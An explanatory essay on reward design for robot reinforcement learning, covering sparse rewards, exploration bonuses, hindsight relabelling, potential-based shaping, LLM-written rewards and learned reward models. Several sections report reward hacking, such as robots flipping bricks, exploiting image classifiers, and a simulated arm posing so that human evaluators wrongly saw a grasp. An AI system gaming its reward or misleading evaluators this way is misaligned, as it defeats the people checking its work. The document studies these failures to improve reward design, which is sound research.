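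If the limit is right, reinforcement learning should need very few parameters to store what it learns. Thinking Machines trained a language model with 8 billion parameters on about 10,000 maths problems, with 32 attempts at each, so the outcomes contained at most 320,000 bits of information. Training a small add-on with 3 million parameters worked as well as training the whole model. That fits the prediction, but the model had already learned from text how to read and calculate.

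### What the bound leaves out

A robot that fails to insert the peg still records hundreds of images of the effects of its movements. From these it can learn, without any reward, that a pushed peg rolls and that a closed gripper carries things along. The bound of one bit per episode applies only to information from the reward. Thinking Machines say the bound may be specific to policy gradients, since a learner that also predicts its observations could extract much more information.

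The number of bits is also a poor measure of their value. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning gives few bits, but that all of them concern success at the task, whereas most of what a network learns by predicting text is irrelevant to any particular task. This would explain why a pretrained language model can improve sharply within tens of updates. It also predicts that the shortage of bits hurts most when a network starts from random weights, because the network must then learn everything from the reward. A policy that learns from pixels this way must learn to interpret images from the same few bits.

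Giving the reward more possible values may not solve the problem. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) points out that a score stored as a 32-bit number raises the limit on information per reward to 32 bits, but that a learner probably couldn't extract more than a few useful ones. A dense reward helps mainly when the extra values track progress, which requires someone to know what progress looks like.

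I think the bit count explains well why learning from a bare success signal is slow, but it gives little reason to believe that people must supply the missing knowledge. The robot could also get that knowledge from its own experience, and several generic methods are designed to make this possible.

### Paying for novelty

Curiosity bonuses reward the learner for reaching unfamiliar situations. As *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) sets it out, the reward at step t becomes

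rₜ = rₜᵉ + β rₜⁱ

where rₜᵉ is the task's own reward, rₜⁱ is the bonus and β sets its weight. In one version, a second network predicts what will happen next, and the bonus is the size of its error. In another, the algorithm counts visits to each situation and pays less for each repeat. A robot that has never touched the peg earns a bonus for touching it. The bonus then wears off, so the robot has a reason to try something else, and eventually it may put the peg in the hole.

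In *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017), Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues tried a bonus proportional to 1/√N, where N is the number of earlier visits to a state. They tested it on three simulated tasks: pushing a box to a target, sliding a puck to a target beyond the arm's reach, and lifting a box to a target in the air. Even after they searched over bonus sizes, the learner made only some progress on sliding and none on pushing or lifting.

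Counting visits requires a rule for when two situations are the same. Andrychowicz and colleagues divided the positions of the object and target into a grid, which requires privileged state. Two camera images are almost never identical, and a moving shadow makes an old situation look new. Bonuses for prediction error have a related weakness called the "noisy TV" problem. A screen showing static remains unpredictable, so a learner that receives these bonuses may keep watching it. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that a bonus that never fades can also pull the final policy away from the best one. Designers often shrink the bonus during training for this reason.

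Irpan judged in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* (2018) that no exploration trick worked consistently across environments. Yin and colleagues still find the more advanced tricks hard to scale because they add complexity.

### Learning from the wrong target

The main proposal of Andrychowicz and colleagues was hindsight experience replay (HER), a way to learn from failed attempts. If a robot tries to push a box to point A and the box stops at point B, the attempt is still a good example of how to push a box to B.

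To learn from failed attempts, the designers give the policy the target as an extra input. After each attempt, the algorithm stores the experience with the original target, A. It then stores a second copy as if the target had been B, a position the box did reach, and recalculates the rewards, so this copy contains a success. The change of target is valid because the target affects which actions the robot chooses, but not how the box responds to them. The learning algorithm must be able to learn from actions chosen for a different target, as Q-learning can. Since one network handles all targets, practice at reaching B also helps with A.

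In one toy problem, the learner must set a row of switches to a given pattern by flipping one at a time, and it receives no useful signal until every switch is right. With 40 switches there are about a trillion patterns, so even a learner that never tried the same pattern twice would be unlikely to find the right one. Ordinary Q-learning solved the problem for up to 13 switches, and Q-learning with hindsight experience replay (HER) solved it for 50.

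DDPG, a relative of Q-learning, failed completely on the three robot tasks with a binary reward, but solved all three almost perfectly when HER was added. The best version of HER drew its substitute targets from positions the object reached later in the same attempt. Andrychowicz and colleagues then ran the lifting policy on a real robot, using a separately trained vision network to estimate the box's position. The policy succeeded in two of five trials, and in all five after they retrained it with noise added to the positions.

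However, half of the lifting task's training attempts began with the box already in the gripper, because the team couldn't train a policy otherwise. When *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* (2017) repeated the task without these starts, HER alone always failed. Andrychowicz and colleagues later found that they could drop these starts if some targets were on the table and others in the air, so the method needed either a designed starting state or a suitable mix of targets.

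HER also assumes that a program can work out which goal any situation achieves, as *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) makes explicit. For a box on a table, that goal is the box's position. If the goal is a complete description of the scene, success requires every detail to match, including the pose of the arm. *Goal Sets, Not Goal States* (2026) treats the choice of which details count as a design decision. The problem is harder with images, because a target photograph also contains the lighting and the background.

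Relabelling is also limited in the peg task because it teaches the robot to move a peg only to places where pegs have already ended up. If no peg has ever entered the hole, none of the substitute targets is inside it, and the network must generalize from pegs on the table to a tight fit that is absent from its training data.

### Practising other things

In *Learning by Playing*, Riedmiller, Hafner and colleagues (2018) gave the robot additional tasks to practise. Their method, scheduled auxiliary control (SAC-X), adds simple sensor-based rewards, such as for touching something, moving an object, or bringing two objects close together in the camera image. Each reward has its own policy, and every policy learns from the experience they all collect. A scheduler switches between policies during an attempt. Once the "move the block" policy works, it tends to leave the gripper near the block,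 where the "lift" policy has a better chance of earning its first reward.

The scheduler can choose at random or favour the sequences that recently earned the most reward on the main task. In simulation, both versions learned to stack one block on another, with a reward only for a finished stack. DDPG never learned it. Learning was slower and less reliable without scheduling, when the robot followed only the main-task policy. Random scheduling took about 5,000 attempts on each of 36 simulated robots, or more than a month of robot time in total, and the learned scheduler was faster.

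Riedmiller and colleagues also replaced the block positions in the policy's input with two camera images. The robot learned more slowly but acquired the same overall behaviour. This is evidence that a policy can learn stacking from pixels without a shaped main-task reward. However, the policy still received joint and touch readings, and a reward for moving the red block requires a way to identify that block.

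On a physical arm, SAC-X learned to lift a block in about 10 hours and then succeeded in all of roughly 50 test trials. It used three auxiliary rewards, for opening the fingers, closing them and being near the block. The team had also simplified the controls from nine joint speeds to four commands for the hand and fingers, because learning with the original controls would have taken several days.

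All of these auxiliary rewards are guidance, because removing them would not change what counts as success. But they take little engineering effort. The same set worked for stacking a banana-shaped object on a block, where a shaped reward would have needed retuning. For putting blocks into a lidded box, the designers added a reward for bringing each object above and close to the box, which is much closer to a hint about the solution. *What, not how* (2020) later applied SAC-X to learning an insertion task from scratch, and it too assumes that a program can calculate every auxiliary reward in any situation.

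### Recent results with images

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that images remain a serious obstacle for generic exploration. *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared four exploration bonuses in MiniGrid, a set of simple grid worlds. Counting visits worked best when the learner received a compact description of the scene, but did much worse with colour images. A maximum entropy bonus, which rewards variety, suffered less from the switch to images, although it was not always the best choice. Grid worlds are far simpler than a robot's workspace, so the result suggests that images could also hinder exploration in robot manipulation, but it is a poor guide to how much.

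Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric*, try to make novelty depend on what matters to the task. Their network places two images far apart if they lead to different rewards or different consequences, so a change in lighting should count for little. This measure can collapse when rewards are sparse, because if every reward is zero, all images end up in the same place. Liang and colleagues prevent the collapse by using predicted rewards with some random spread, and they report better results than recent alternatives on image-based versions of MetaWorld's simulated robot-arm tasks. The random spread contains no information about the task, so the learner still needs real rewards to find out which differences matter.

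Other recent methods start with a network that already has some skill. *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the idea behind HER to vision-language-action models. When the robot fails at an instruction, the method relabels the attempt with a task the robot did accomplish and trains on the relabeled attempt, so that progress carries over to the original instruction. An untrained network would seldom accomplish a task useful enough to train on.

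*Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine, 2026) addresses the problem of deciding which actions deserve credit. The method trains a classifier to distinguish moments in the robot's successful attempts from moments in its failures, then adds a reward for moments that resemble the successes. It made fine-tuning a vision-language-action model about twice as fast and also worked on real robots. Nobody has to define progress by hand, but the classifier needs successful attempts to learn from, so it can't help a robot achieve its first success.

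## What does a person write into a dense reward?

A dense reward defines partial progress, and that definition contains much of what its designer knows about the task. *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (Popov, Heess and colleagues, 2017) uses a reward short enough to examine term by term. In the paper's task, a simulated arm with a three-fingered gripper had 7.5 seconds to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another.

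### A reward for stacking bricks

The reward at each step depends on how far the robot has got:

| Situation | Reward per step | What the designers had to know |
|---|---|---|
| Gripper approaching the first brick | 0 to 0.125, higher when closer | The robot must go to this brick first, leading with the point where its closed fingertips would meet |
| That point inside a box around the brick | 0.125 | How close is close enough to try a grasp |
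| First brick at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 | A brick can only be that high if the gripper is holding it |
| Held brick approaching the second brick | 0.25 to 0.5, higher when closer | Where the held brick has to go |
| Bricks stacked | 1 | The definition of success |

Only the last row specifies the task. The others are guidance, and together they amount to a plan to reach, grasp, carry and stack the brick. The reward encodes this order implicitly, because each stage earns more than the one before. Holding the brick just above its destination earns at most 0.5 per step, half of what a finished stack earns, so a robot with time left earns more by finishing.

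Popov and colleagues also trained robots with some of the reward terms removed. With only the final reward, the robot never learned the task. When they added a reward for grasping, it learned to grasp, but slowly. Adding another for reaching the brick made grasping much quicker to learn, but the robot still did not learn to stack. It learned to stack only when they also included the two distance terms, which guide it continuously towards the first brick and then towards the second.

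Every row of the table requires the exact position of at least one brick, and Popov and colleagues point out that measuring these positions on a real robot takes extra equipment. Training a policy on camera images would still require the positions, because the reward uses them. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pixels*, raise the same objection to reward code in general.

### Collecting the reward without doing the task

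While designing these terms, Popov and colleagues saw several unexpected behaviours. In one case, the robot gripped the brick in a way that made stacking impossible, because the grasping reward was the same for good and useless grips. In another, it avoided stacking the brick because lowering it would have ended the grasping reward before the stacking reward began. In a third, it flipped the brick over instead of lifting it, because the designers had measured the brick's height at the wrong point. According to Irpan, that point was the bottom face, and tipping the brick raised that face without a grasp.

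Irpan's essay collects similar cases, several of them secondhand. One researcher rewarded a simulated hand for how far a nail went into a hole, and the hand punched the nail in without using the hammer. After the researcher added a reward for picking up the hammer, the hand picked it up and threw it at the nail. In another case, a simulated arm had to reach a point defined relative to a table that wasn't fixed to the floor. The arm knocked the table over, and the target happened to land beside the arm.

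Adding a constant to every step's reward can also change the best behaviour if the agent can end an attempt early, though it makes no difference if all attempts last equally long. Irpan describes an agent that learned to leave a room as fast as possible, because leaving ended the attempt and staying mostly brought negative rewards. Freitag, Åkesson and Chehreghani (2026), in *Decoupling Task and Behavior*, scaled several reward terms to run from −1 to 1 rather than from −1 to 0, to discourage a mobile robot from crashing immediately.

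Irpan considers such exploits less common than a failure of exploration, in which the robot settles into mediocre behaviour and never finds anything better. One simulated two-legged runner, rewarded for its forward speed, learned to slide along on its back, even though the reward correctly favoured running.

### Bonuses that cannot change the best policy

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a way to add guidance without changing which policies are best. The designer chooses a potential function Φ, which assigns a number to every state as an estimate of how promising it is. When the robot moves from state s to state s′, it receives its usual reward plus

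F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. The robot gains when it moves to a more promising state and has to pay when it moves back. Over three steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so it cancels, as in any telescoping sum. The total over n steps is γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). If Φ is zero in whatever state ends the attempt, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The robot's actions cannot affect where it started, so the bonuses shift the return of every policy from that start by the same amount and leave the policies' ranking unchanged.

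A plain bonus for being near the goal lacks this property. Suppose the peg is already beside the hole, 300 steps remain, γ is 0.99, and inserting the peg earns 1 and ends the attempt. One designer adds 0.1 for every step that leaves the peg beside the hole. Another uses a potential of 0.5 beside the hole and 0 once the attempt is over. The returns are:

| Behaviour | Success reward only | With 0.1 per step | With the potential |
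|---|---|---|---|
| Insert the peg at once | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Hover for 100 steps, then insert it | 0.37 | 6.7 | −0.13 |
| Hover until time runs out | 0 | 9.5 | −0.5 |

With the plain bonus, the robot earns the most by waiting. Waiting one more step earns the bonus and reduces the value of the later insertion from 1 to 0.99, so waiting is worthwhile unless the bonus is cut to 0.01 or less. With the potential, every return is 0.5 lower than with the success reward alone, so inserting immediately remains the best choice. The progress reward for OpenAI's Rubik's Cube hand had nearly this form, since it was based on the change in distance to the subgoal.

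Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change to the reward, apart from multiplying all of it by a positive number, may make a worse policy optimal unless the designer knows more about the environment. Popov and colleagues' per-step values are therefore not guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy, although they worked in the end.

Müller and Kudenko (2026) note in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* that when attempts have a limited length, the guarantee holds only if the potential is zero in every final state. A robot that is beside the hole when time runs out therefore loses the shaping reward it gained by getting there.

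Xu and colleagues consider this cancelling a practical weakness. A robot that lifts an object and drops it at the last moment gets almost the same return as one that never touched it, so the robot has trouble learning that lifting was useful. Judged by success alone, though, the two attempts are equally bad, and the guarantee depends on treating them that way. To address the weakness, Xu and colleagues record the highest milestone the robot has reached, add that record to the state, and give it a potential too. Their proof that this preserves the best policy sums rewards indefinitely. In a timed attempt, the zero-potential condition would cancel the milestone bonuses as well.

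### When does shaping save practice?

A guarantee about the best policy doesn't mean that the robot will find it sooner. Wiewiora shows in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with Φ added to its initial value estimates and no bonuses makes the same updates throughout training as a learner that receives the bonuses. A potential is therefore a first guess about how much return each state can lead to. A perfect guess would let the robot choose well by looking one step ahead, but the robot would have to unlearn a bad one first.

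*Unpacking Reward Shaping* (Gupta, Zhai and colleagues, 2022) analyses how much a rough estimate of each state's value can help. Without information about where the reward is, even the best general exploration method must, in the worst case, visit every state at least once. Suppose a designer supplies an estimate Ṽ(s) such that the highest return achievable from s is at most β times Ṽ(s). The learner then has a ceiling on the return from every state. If the ceiling on the return from an action is lower than the return the learner can achieve another way, it can drop that action after a limited number of tries and ignore every state reachable only through such actions.

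On the peg task, an estimate that assigns very little value to states with the peg on the floor would spare the robot from exploring everything an arm can do there. The number of tries needed to rule out a bad action grows with (βṼₘₐₓ/Δ)², where Ṽₘₐₓ is the largest estimate and Δ is the gap between the upper bound on the action's value and what the robot can achieve. The robot therefore needs more practice when the estimates are loose or the gap is small.

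In simulated mazes, shaping helped a lot when the agent started in the middle of a long corridor with the goal at one end, because the agent could rule out the other half. It helped much less in a single corridor with nothing to rule out. These mazes have few enough states to list, and Gupta and colleagues made their value estimates by distorting the true values, which a robot designer wouldn't know. Their algorithm also uses the estimates to limit exploration bonuses and cap its value predictions, rather than just adding them to the reward. The theory explains why a rough hint can greatly reduce the practice an agent needs, but it doesn't predict how large the reduction will be when a particular distance term is used with PPO on a robot.

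Gupta and colleagues also observe that practitioners rarely use potential-based shaping and usually write heuristic rewards that may change the best policy.

### How people tune rewards

Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 expert practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023) and found that 92% had designed their most recent reward by trial and error. They then watched 30 people with reinforcement learning experience, mostly graduate students, design a reward for a small grid world. The grid has food in one corner and water in another, and the agent should spend as many of its 200 steps as possible not hungry. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and thirst returns at random. Participants had an hour to choose an algorithm, its settings and four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

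Even here, 53% submitted a reward whose best policy was not the intended one for at least one placement of food and water. One participant gave 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty and −0.35 for being thirsty but not hungry. The best policy under that reward was to stay at the water and drink forever. Most participants (83%) had ranked the four situations by how good each seemed, and only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. The bonus for hovering beside the hole comes from the same mistake of rewarding a situation for how good it seems without considering how the reward adds up.

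Although every available algorithm could learn from the plain measure of success, 97% of participants added guidance to the reward. The rewards they chose also suited particular algorithms. Of 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked for at least the easy layouts, 15 had discarded a reward that did much better than the one they submitted when used with at least one of three standard algorithms.

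In a separate test, Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 reward functions under discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 and found almost no correlation between the two rankings. A hand-tuned reward can therefore contain knowledge about the quirks of one learning algorithm as well as about the task. The study used a grid world and a one-hour session, so it is weak evidence of how often professional roboticists make these errors, but robot rewards usually have more terms and involve harder physics.

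Freitag and colleagues show how much the weights can matter in manipulation. They added penalties for abrupt, jerky and large movements to the existing dense rewards of four simulated tasks from ManiSkill3, a collection of robot training environments. When the penalties carried a quarter of the weight from the start, policies succeeded in 62.1% of attempts on average. Success rose to 97.6% when training began without the penalties and added them after progress levelled off. With three quarters of the weight on the penalties, both approaches failed almost completely. The penalties had discouraged the movements the robot needed to discover how to do the task. So a person has to choose when each term applies as well as how much weight it gets.

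### Letting a language model write the reward

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, gave this trial and error to GPT-4. Their method, which Park and colleagues later extended, works as follows:

1. GPT-4 receives a description of the task, the code that defines the simulator's variables, and general advice on writing rewards. A script leaves out any existing reward code.
2. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions.
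3. The simulator trains a policy with each one that runs.
4. A task score supplied by people ranks the policies. For the two-handed tasks, this score is simply success or failure.
5. A program describes in text how each reward term and the task score changed during training. GPT-4 receives this summary with the best reward so far and writes 16 new versions.

Ma and colleagues ran five rounds and repeated the search five times, for a total of 400 candidate rewards per task. The final rewards did as well as or better than those of the benchmarks' designers on 24 of 29 simulated tasks (83%). Eureka was at a disadvantage because the learning algorithm's settings had been tuned for the human rewards, but it could also try hundreds of candidates against the same score used in the comparison. When GPT-4 received only the task score in step 5, without the values of the individual terms, average performance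 on the nine tasks from the Isaac benchmark fell by 28.6%.

The reward code that Ma and colleagues print for turning an object in a robot hand shows the strengths and limits of this search. It combines a term for matching the target orientation, a term for the distance between fingertips and object, and a penalty for fast rotation. The first version added the distance to the reward, so the hand gained reward by keeping its fingers away from the object. A later version corrected this by making the term shrink with distance. But that version's rotation penalty is largest just above its speed threshold and almost disappears at high speeds, the reverse of what its name suggests. The search tests only whether a reward leads to a high score, so it can miss a term that doesn't make sense.

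Eureka removes much of the work of writing guidance, but people still write the task score, build the simulator, and choose the starting states and action space. The code GPT-4 receives already contains variables such as the fingertip positions and the target orientation. Ma and colleagues suggest that people are good at identifying which variables matter and worse at combining them into a reward. In support, they found that starting the search from a human reward gave better results than either the human reward alone or Eureka without it, on every task where they tried it.

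Eureka's most striking demonstration, a simulated hand that spins a pen, also needed a curriculum. The researchers first trained the hand to turn the pen to random orientations, then on the spinning sequence. A policy trained directly on spinning with a Eureka reward did not complete a single cycle.

### Potentials from images

Two methods from 2026 combine pretrained models with potential-based shaping, so that the models' mistakes shouldn't change which policy is best. Müller and Kudenko have a vision-language model compare pairs of images from the robot's own attempts and pick the one closer to a goal described in words. They train a second network to predict these preferences and use its output, which ranges from 0 to 0.9, as the potential. The success reward is 1, which is higher than any potential, so the robot still gains by reaching the goal.

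Learning was faster with the method than with the success reward alone on all five main tasks, including pressing a button and opening a microwave. On the button task, the method also beat a human-designed reward. When Müller and Kudenko used a similar preference model directly as an extra reward, without the potential formula, it interfered with learning on three of the five tasks.

The model's judgements were often poor. Its accuracy ranged from 48% to 75% across seven tasks, while always choosing the same position would have scored 49.5%. On four of the tasks, it chose the second picture at least 80% of the time, whatever the pictures showed. To test how much accuracy matters, the researchers replaced the model with a program that gave wrong answers at a set rate. More accurate answers led to faster learning, but even when every answer was wrong, the robot eventually learned the task and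 did better than with the success reward alone. Part of the benefit therefore seems to come from extra exploration rather than from the model's knowledge.

The policy receives the exact positions of the robot and the objects, so it is not learning from pixels. Only the preference model receives the images. The simulator supplies the success reward, and people had to adjust two of the kitchen descriptions to specify which burner they meant and where the light switch was.

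Xu and colleagues applied the idea to a physical robot arm. A person or an object detector marks the gripper, the object and the target once in a reference image. Pretrained vision networks then find the same regions in each new attempt and track points on them in three dimensions. A language model uses five demonstrations to write a potential function over these points, and an optimizer tunes its numerical constants. The reward therefore explicitly includes a perception system, which would be unnecessary in a simulator.

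One of their tasks was inserting a peg into a tight hole. After 20 minutes of training, the arm succeeded in all 20 attempts with the learned potential and in none with only a success signal from a classifier. After an hour with the success signal alone, it succeeded in 8 of 20. The policies started with five demonstrations of the insertion, in addition to the five used to learn the potential.

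## What happens when the reward is learned from images, videos or language?

Even when a policy learns from pixels, a hand-written reward often needs its own vision system or extra sensors. Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019) argue in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* that this defeats the purpose of end-to-end learning. They point to earlier projects that used thermal cameras to track liquids or accelerometers to measure a door's movement. Each new task needs new equipment, and the tracking system, unlike the policy, doesn't improve with practice.

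One alternative to writing a formula for the reward is a reward model, a neural network that calculates the reward from images. A person supplies examples of success and answers a few questions.

### Why a fixed classifier gets fooled

The simplest reward model is a classifier. A person collects images of the finished task and images of failures, and a network learns to estimate the probability p that a new image shows success. The reward is log p, which is 0 when p is 1, −0.7 when p is 0.5 and −4.6 when p is 0.01. The estimate often rises gradually as the robot nears the goal, so this reward can guide the robot as well as specify the task.

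However, the classifier is reliable only on images similar to its training images, and a reinforcement learning algorithm will exploit any image that scores highly. Singh (2019), in *End-to-end deep reinforcement learning without reward engineering*, describes a robot that had to push a green object onto a red marker. The robot moved its arm in a peculiar way that did not appear in the training examples of failure, and the classifier gave a success probability of 1.0 although the task was unsolved. Preventing this in advance would require images of every kind of failure the robot might produce.

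Singh and colleagues get those images from the robot's own attempts. Their method, VICE-RAQ, works as follows:

1. A person supplies about 80 images of the finished task, but no failures or demonstrations.
2. The robot practises with the classifier's output as its reward and stores the images it records.
3. The classifier learns to distinguish the person's images from the stored ones, all of which count as failures.
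4. At fixed intervals, the program picks the highest-scoring image since its last question and asks the person whether it shows success. After a yes, the image joins the success examples. After a no, nothing changes, because the image already counts as a failure.
5. The robot goes back to practising with the updated classifier.

If the robot finds an odd arm movement that earns a high score, it repeats the movement, and images of it accumulate among the failures. The classifier then lowers their score, so the trick stops working. However, step 3 also counts genuine successes as failures. The questions partly correct this by adding some of the robot's successes to the person's examples. Singh and colleagues also tried the standard approach of asking about the images the classifier was least sure of, but it worked poorly. The most useful images to check are failures with high scores, because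 those are the ones that mislead the robot.

They tested the method on a real arm. The policy's only input was an 84-by-84-pixel image, without even the arm's joint angles. The success rates come from ten trials each:

| Task | Practice time | Questions | Full method | Questions only | Robot's own negatives only | Fixed classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a mug onto a coaster | 90 minutes | 25 | 100% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
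| Drape a cloth over a box | 4 hours | 50 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Put a book on a shelf | 3 hours | 75 | 100% | 0% | 60% | 0% |

The reward for the cloth task is hard to write by hand. When the researchers rewarded the gripper for nearing a target position, it moved there in a straight line and failed to drape the cloth. The book task had several correct outcomes because the shelf had more than one empty slot. The success images showed books in different slots, and the robot usually chose the nearest slot.

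In simulation, the learned reward worked better than the true success signal. When the task was to open a cabinet door, training with the correct sparse reward failed in almost every run, while the full method reached nearly 100% success in all five. The classifier therefore provided guidance that the success signal lacked, which the researchers encouraged by also training it on blends of two images with blended labels, so that its score changes more gradually between failure and success. The starting states also helped, since the cloth and the book were already in the real arm's gripper, and the simulated door was already slightly open in half of the attempts.

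### When a person is the judge

A robot can also fool a human evaluator. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), people compare pairs of short clips of a robot or game, and a reward model learns to predict which clip they prefer. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the learner's interactions with its environment. OpenAI's post about this work, *Learning from human preferences*, describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead learned to hold its manipulator in front of it, which looked like a grasp from the camera's position.

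The evaluators were rewarding how the grasp looked from one camera. The researchers fixed this case by adding thick white lines to the scene as visual cues, a small piece of task-specific engineering. The peg task has the same weakness, because a camera pointing straight down may not show whether a peg is in the hole or just above it.

Comparisons also took a lot of human effort. Singh and colleagues say that the method needed about a thousand per task even in simulation, and that early in training it can be hard to choose between two clips because both are equally bad.

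### Drawing progress as a curve

Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning*, collect much more information from each recording. An annotator scrolls through a video of an attempt and draws a curve showing how close the robot is to completing the task at each moment. When the task is complete, the annotator draws the curve inside a green band at the top of the graph. One person can score hundreds of frames a minute this way.

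Annotators largely agreed on which moments in a video were better than others, but they used different scales. The reward model therefore learns the order of the moments rather than the exact height of an annotator's curve. If the curve is more than 0.2 higher at one moment than at another, training pushes the model's score for the first moment to be at least 0.1 higher than its score for the second. Training also pushes the scores of moments when the task is complete above 0.9 and those of all other moments below 0.7.

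The team had stored over 400 hours of robot recordings. Some came from people steering the arm, some from trained policies, and some from a script that moved the gripper to random places. The reward model for a new task scores every old recording in a dataset, whatever the robot was trying to do. A failed attempt at stacking, for example, may contain a good lift. The policy then learns from the rescored recordings, without new practice on the robot. Hindsight experience replay reuses failures in a similar way, but it needs a program to determine which goal an attempt achieved.

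Annotators sketched 894 episodes for lifting a green block, 1,201 for stacking it on a red one and 585 for lifting a cloth. Each dataset contained about 41,000 episodes, so annotators scored at most 3% of them by hand. The robot lifted ordinary green blocks in 80% of trials and new green objects in 50%. It succeeded at stacking in 60% of trials with the ordinary blocks and 40% with the new objects, and it lifted the cloth in 74%.

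The old recordings were essential. Policies trained only on episodes of their own task failed in almost every condition. Removing the random script's recordings, which rarely contained anything relevant to the task, reduced success at lifting unfamiliar objects from 50% to 20%. Each condition had only ten trials, but the effect of leaving out episodes of other tasks is too large to be chance.

Early policies often exploited the reward model's high scores for unwanted behaviour, which Cabi and colleagues call "delusions". Annotators then sketched some of these episodes, and the team retrained the reward model and the policy. This usually took two or three rounds. A person has to notice the problem first, whereas VICE-RAQ adds the robot's failures to the training data automatically.

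The team also trained a robot to insert a USB plug, a task similar to the peg task. The policy and reward model learned together while the robot practised. People first recorded and sketched 100 demonstrations, and an annotator added about 65 sketches during training. The average success rate over three runs passed 80% within eight hours. The robot worked in a space of only 8 by 8 by 15 centimetres, so it never had to search far for the port. Cabi and colleagues note that sketching suits tasks with steady progress and would be hard to use for walking, which repeats in cycles, or for tasks in which speed matters.

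### Reward models for many tasks

VICE-RAQ and sketching both require people to label new examples for every task. Newer reward models take a description of the task in words along with the video, so researchers can train them once and reuse them. But most available training videos show successful demonstrations, and a model trained only on these may learn that the score should always rise as the video goes on. Researchers therefore create artificial failures from the successful videos.

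Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *ReWiND*, create artificial failures by playing parts of demonstration videos backwards. They train the reward model to output t/T at frame t of a demonstration with T frames, so the target score is 0.5 halfway through. For a failure, they play the video up to some frame and then rewind it, lowering the target as it rewinds. A rewound grasp looks like a robot dropping the object. If the video and the instruction don't match, the target is zero throughout. The training data consist of about five demonstrations for each of 15 to 20 tasks in the robot's own workspace, plus about 356,000 recordings from Open X-Embodiment, a public collection of data from many robots.

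Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, score each whole attempt from 1 to 5. To create lower-scoring examples, they keep the video of a success and change the instruction. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a partial success at putting the pepper on a shelf and a failure at cleaning the pot. They call this the inverse of hindsight experience replay because it turns successes into failures. They also cut videos short to show partly finished tasks. Language models write and check most of these labels. The 45,072 training examples also include real failures from RoboArena, a project where people test robot policies and score the results.

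*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) trains a reward model on over a million recordings from people and 21 types of robot, including many real failures. It is hard to say how much progress a failed attempt had made at each moment, but easy to say that a successful attempt is better. The model therefore learns to score progress from successful demonstrations and to pick the better of two videos. A third output estimates whether the task is complete.

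Each project tested its model on different data:

- ReWiND scored videos of 17 simulated tasks that were not in its training data. The correlation between its score and time in successful videos was 0.83, compared with 0.64 for the best alternative. It also had to rank failures, near-successes and successes, and the rank correlation was 0.82. Without the rewound videos it fell to 0.56.
- RoboReward scored 2,831 attempts by 14 types of robot, and people checked every label. The larger of its two versions was off by 0.67 points on average, compared with 0.69 for GPT-5 mini, 0.81 for GPT-5 and 0.91 for Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5. These competitors are 2025 models, so newer ones may do better. For the smaller version, leaving out the artificial failures increased the error from 0.85 to 1.45.
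- Robometer ranked attempts from 976 new recordings, made at three institutions. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance, it scored 0.64, and the two versions of RoboReward scored 0.50 and 0.47. Training on progress alone gave 0.31, adding comparisons raised this to 0.54, and adding the real failures raised it to 0.64.

Using time as a measure of progress is a design decision, and sometimes a bad one. If a person spends half of a peg demonstration lining up the peg, the model learns that lining it up is half the task. Krack, Jülg and colleagues (2026) object in *Rewarding DINO* that such a reward describes one particular solution and gives little information about situations the demonstrations never reached, which are common when a policy learns from scratch. Their own model learns from images to reproduce the hand-written rewards of 24 simulated tasks. When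 two images differed moderately in true reward, it ranked them correctly more than 80% of the time. Once trained, it doesn't need object positions, but its training labels still come from rewards that people designed.

### Do policies learn more with these rewards?

ReWiND gives the clearest evidence that a learned progress score can help when success signals are too rare to learn from alone. Zhang and colleagues trained policies on 20 simulated tasks, then let them practise eight new ones. The policies' success rate stayed near zero with only a success signal, but adding ReWiND's progress score raised the typical rate to 79%. On a real two-armed robot, an hour of practice with ReWiND raised average success on five tasks from 12% to 68%.

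Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) take a different approach in *RARM*, which needs one successful demonstration of each new task. Their model, trained on ordinary videos, compares the robot's last few frames with every part of the demonstration to find the closest match. If the match is good enough and lies further along than the robot has been before, the robot gets a reward of 1. Otherwise it gets nothing, so it can't collect rewards by hovering or repeating a step. However, a big jump forward gets the same reward as a small step.

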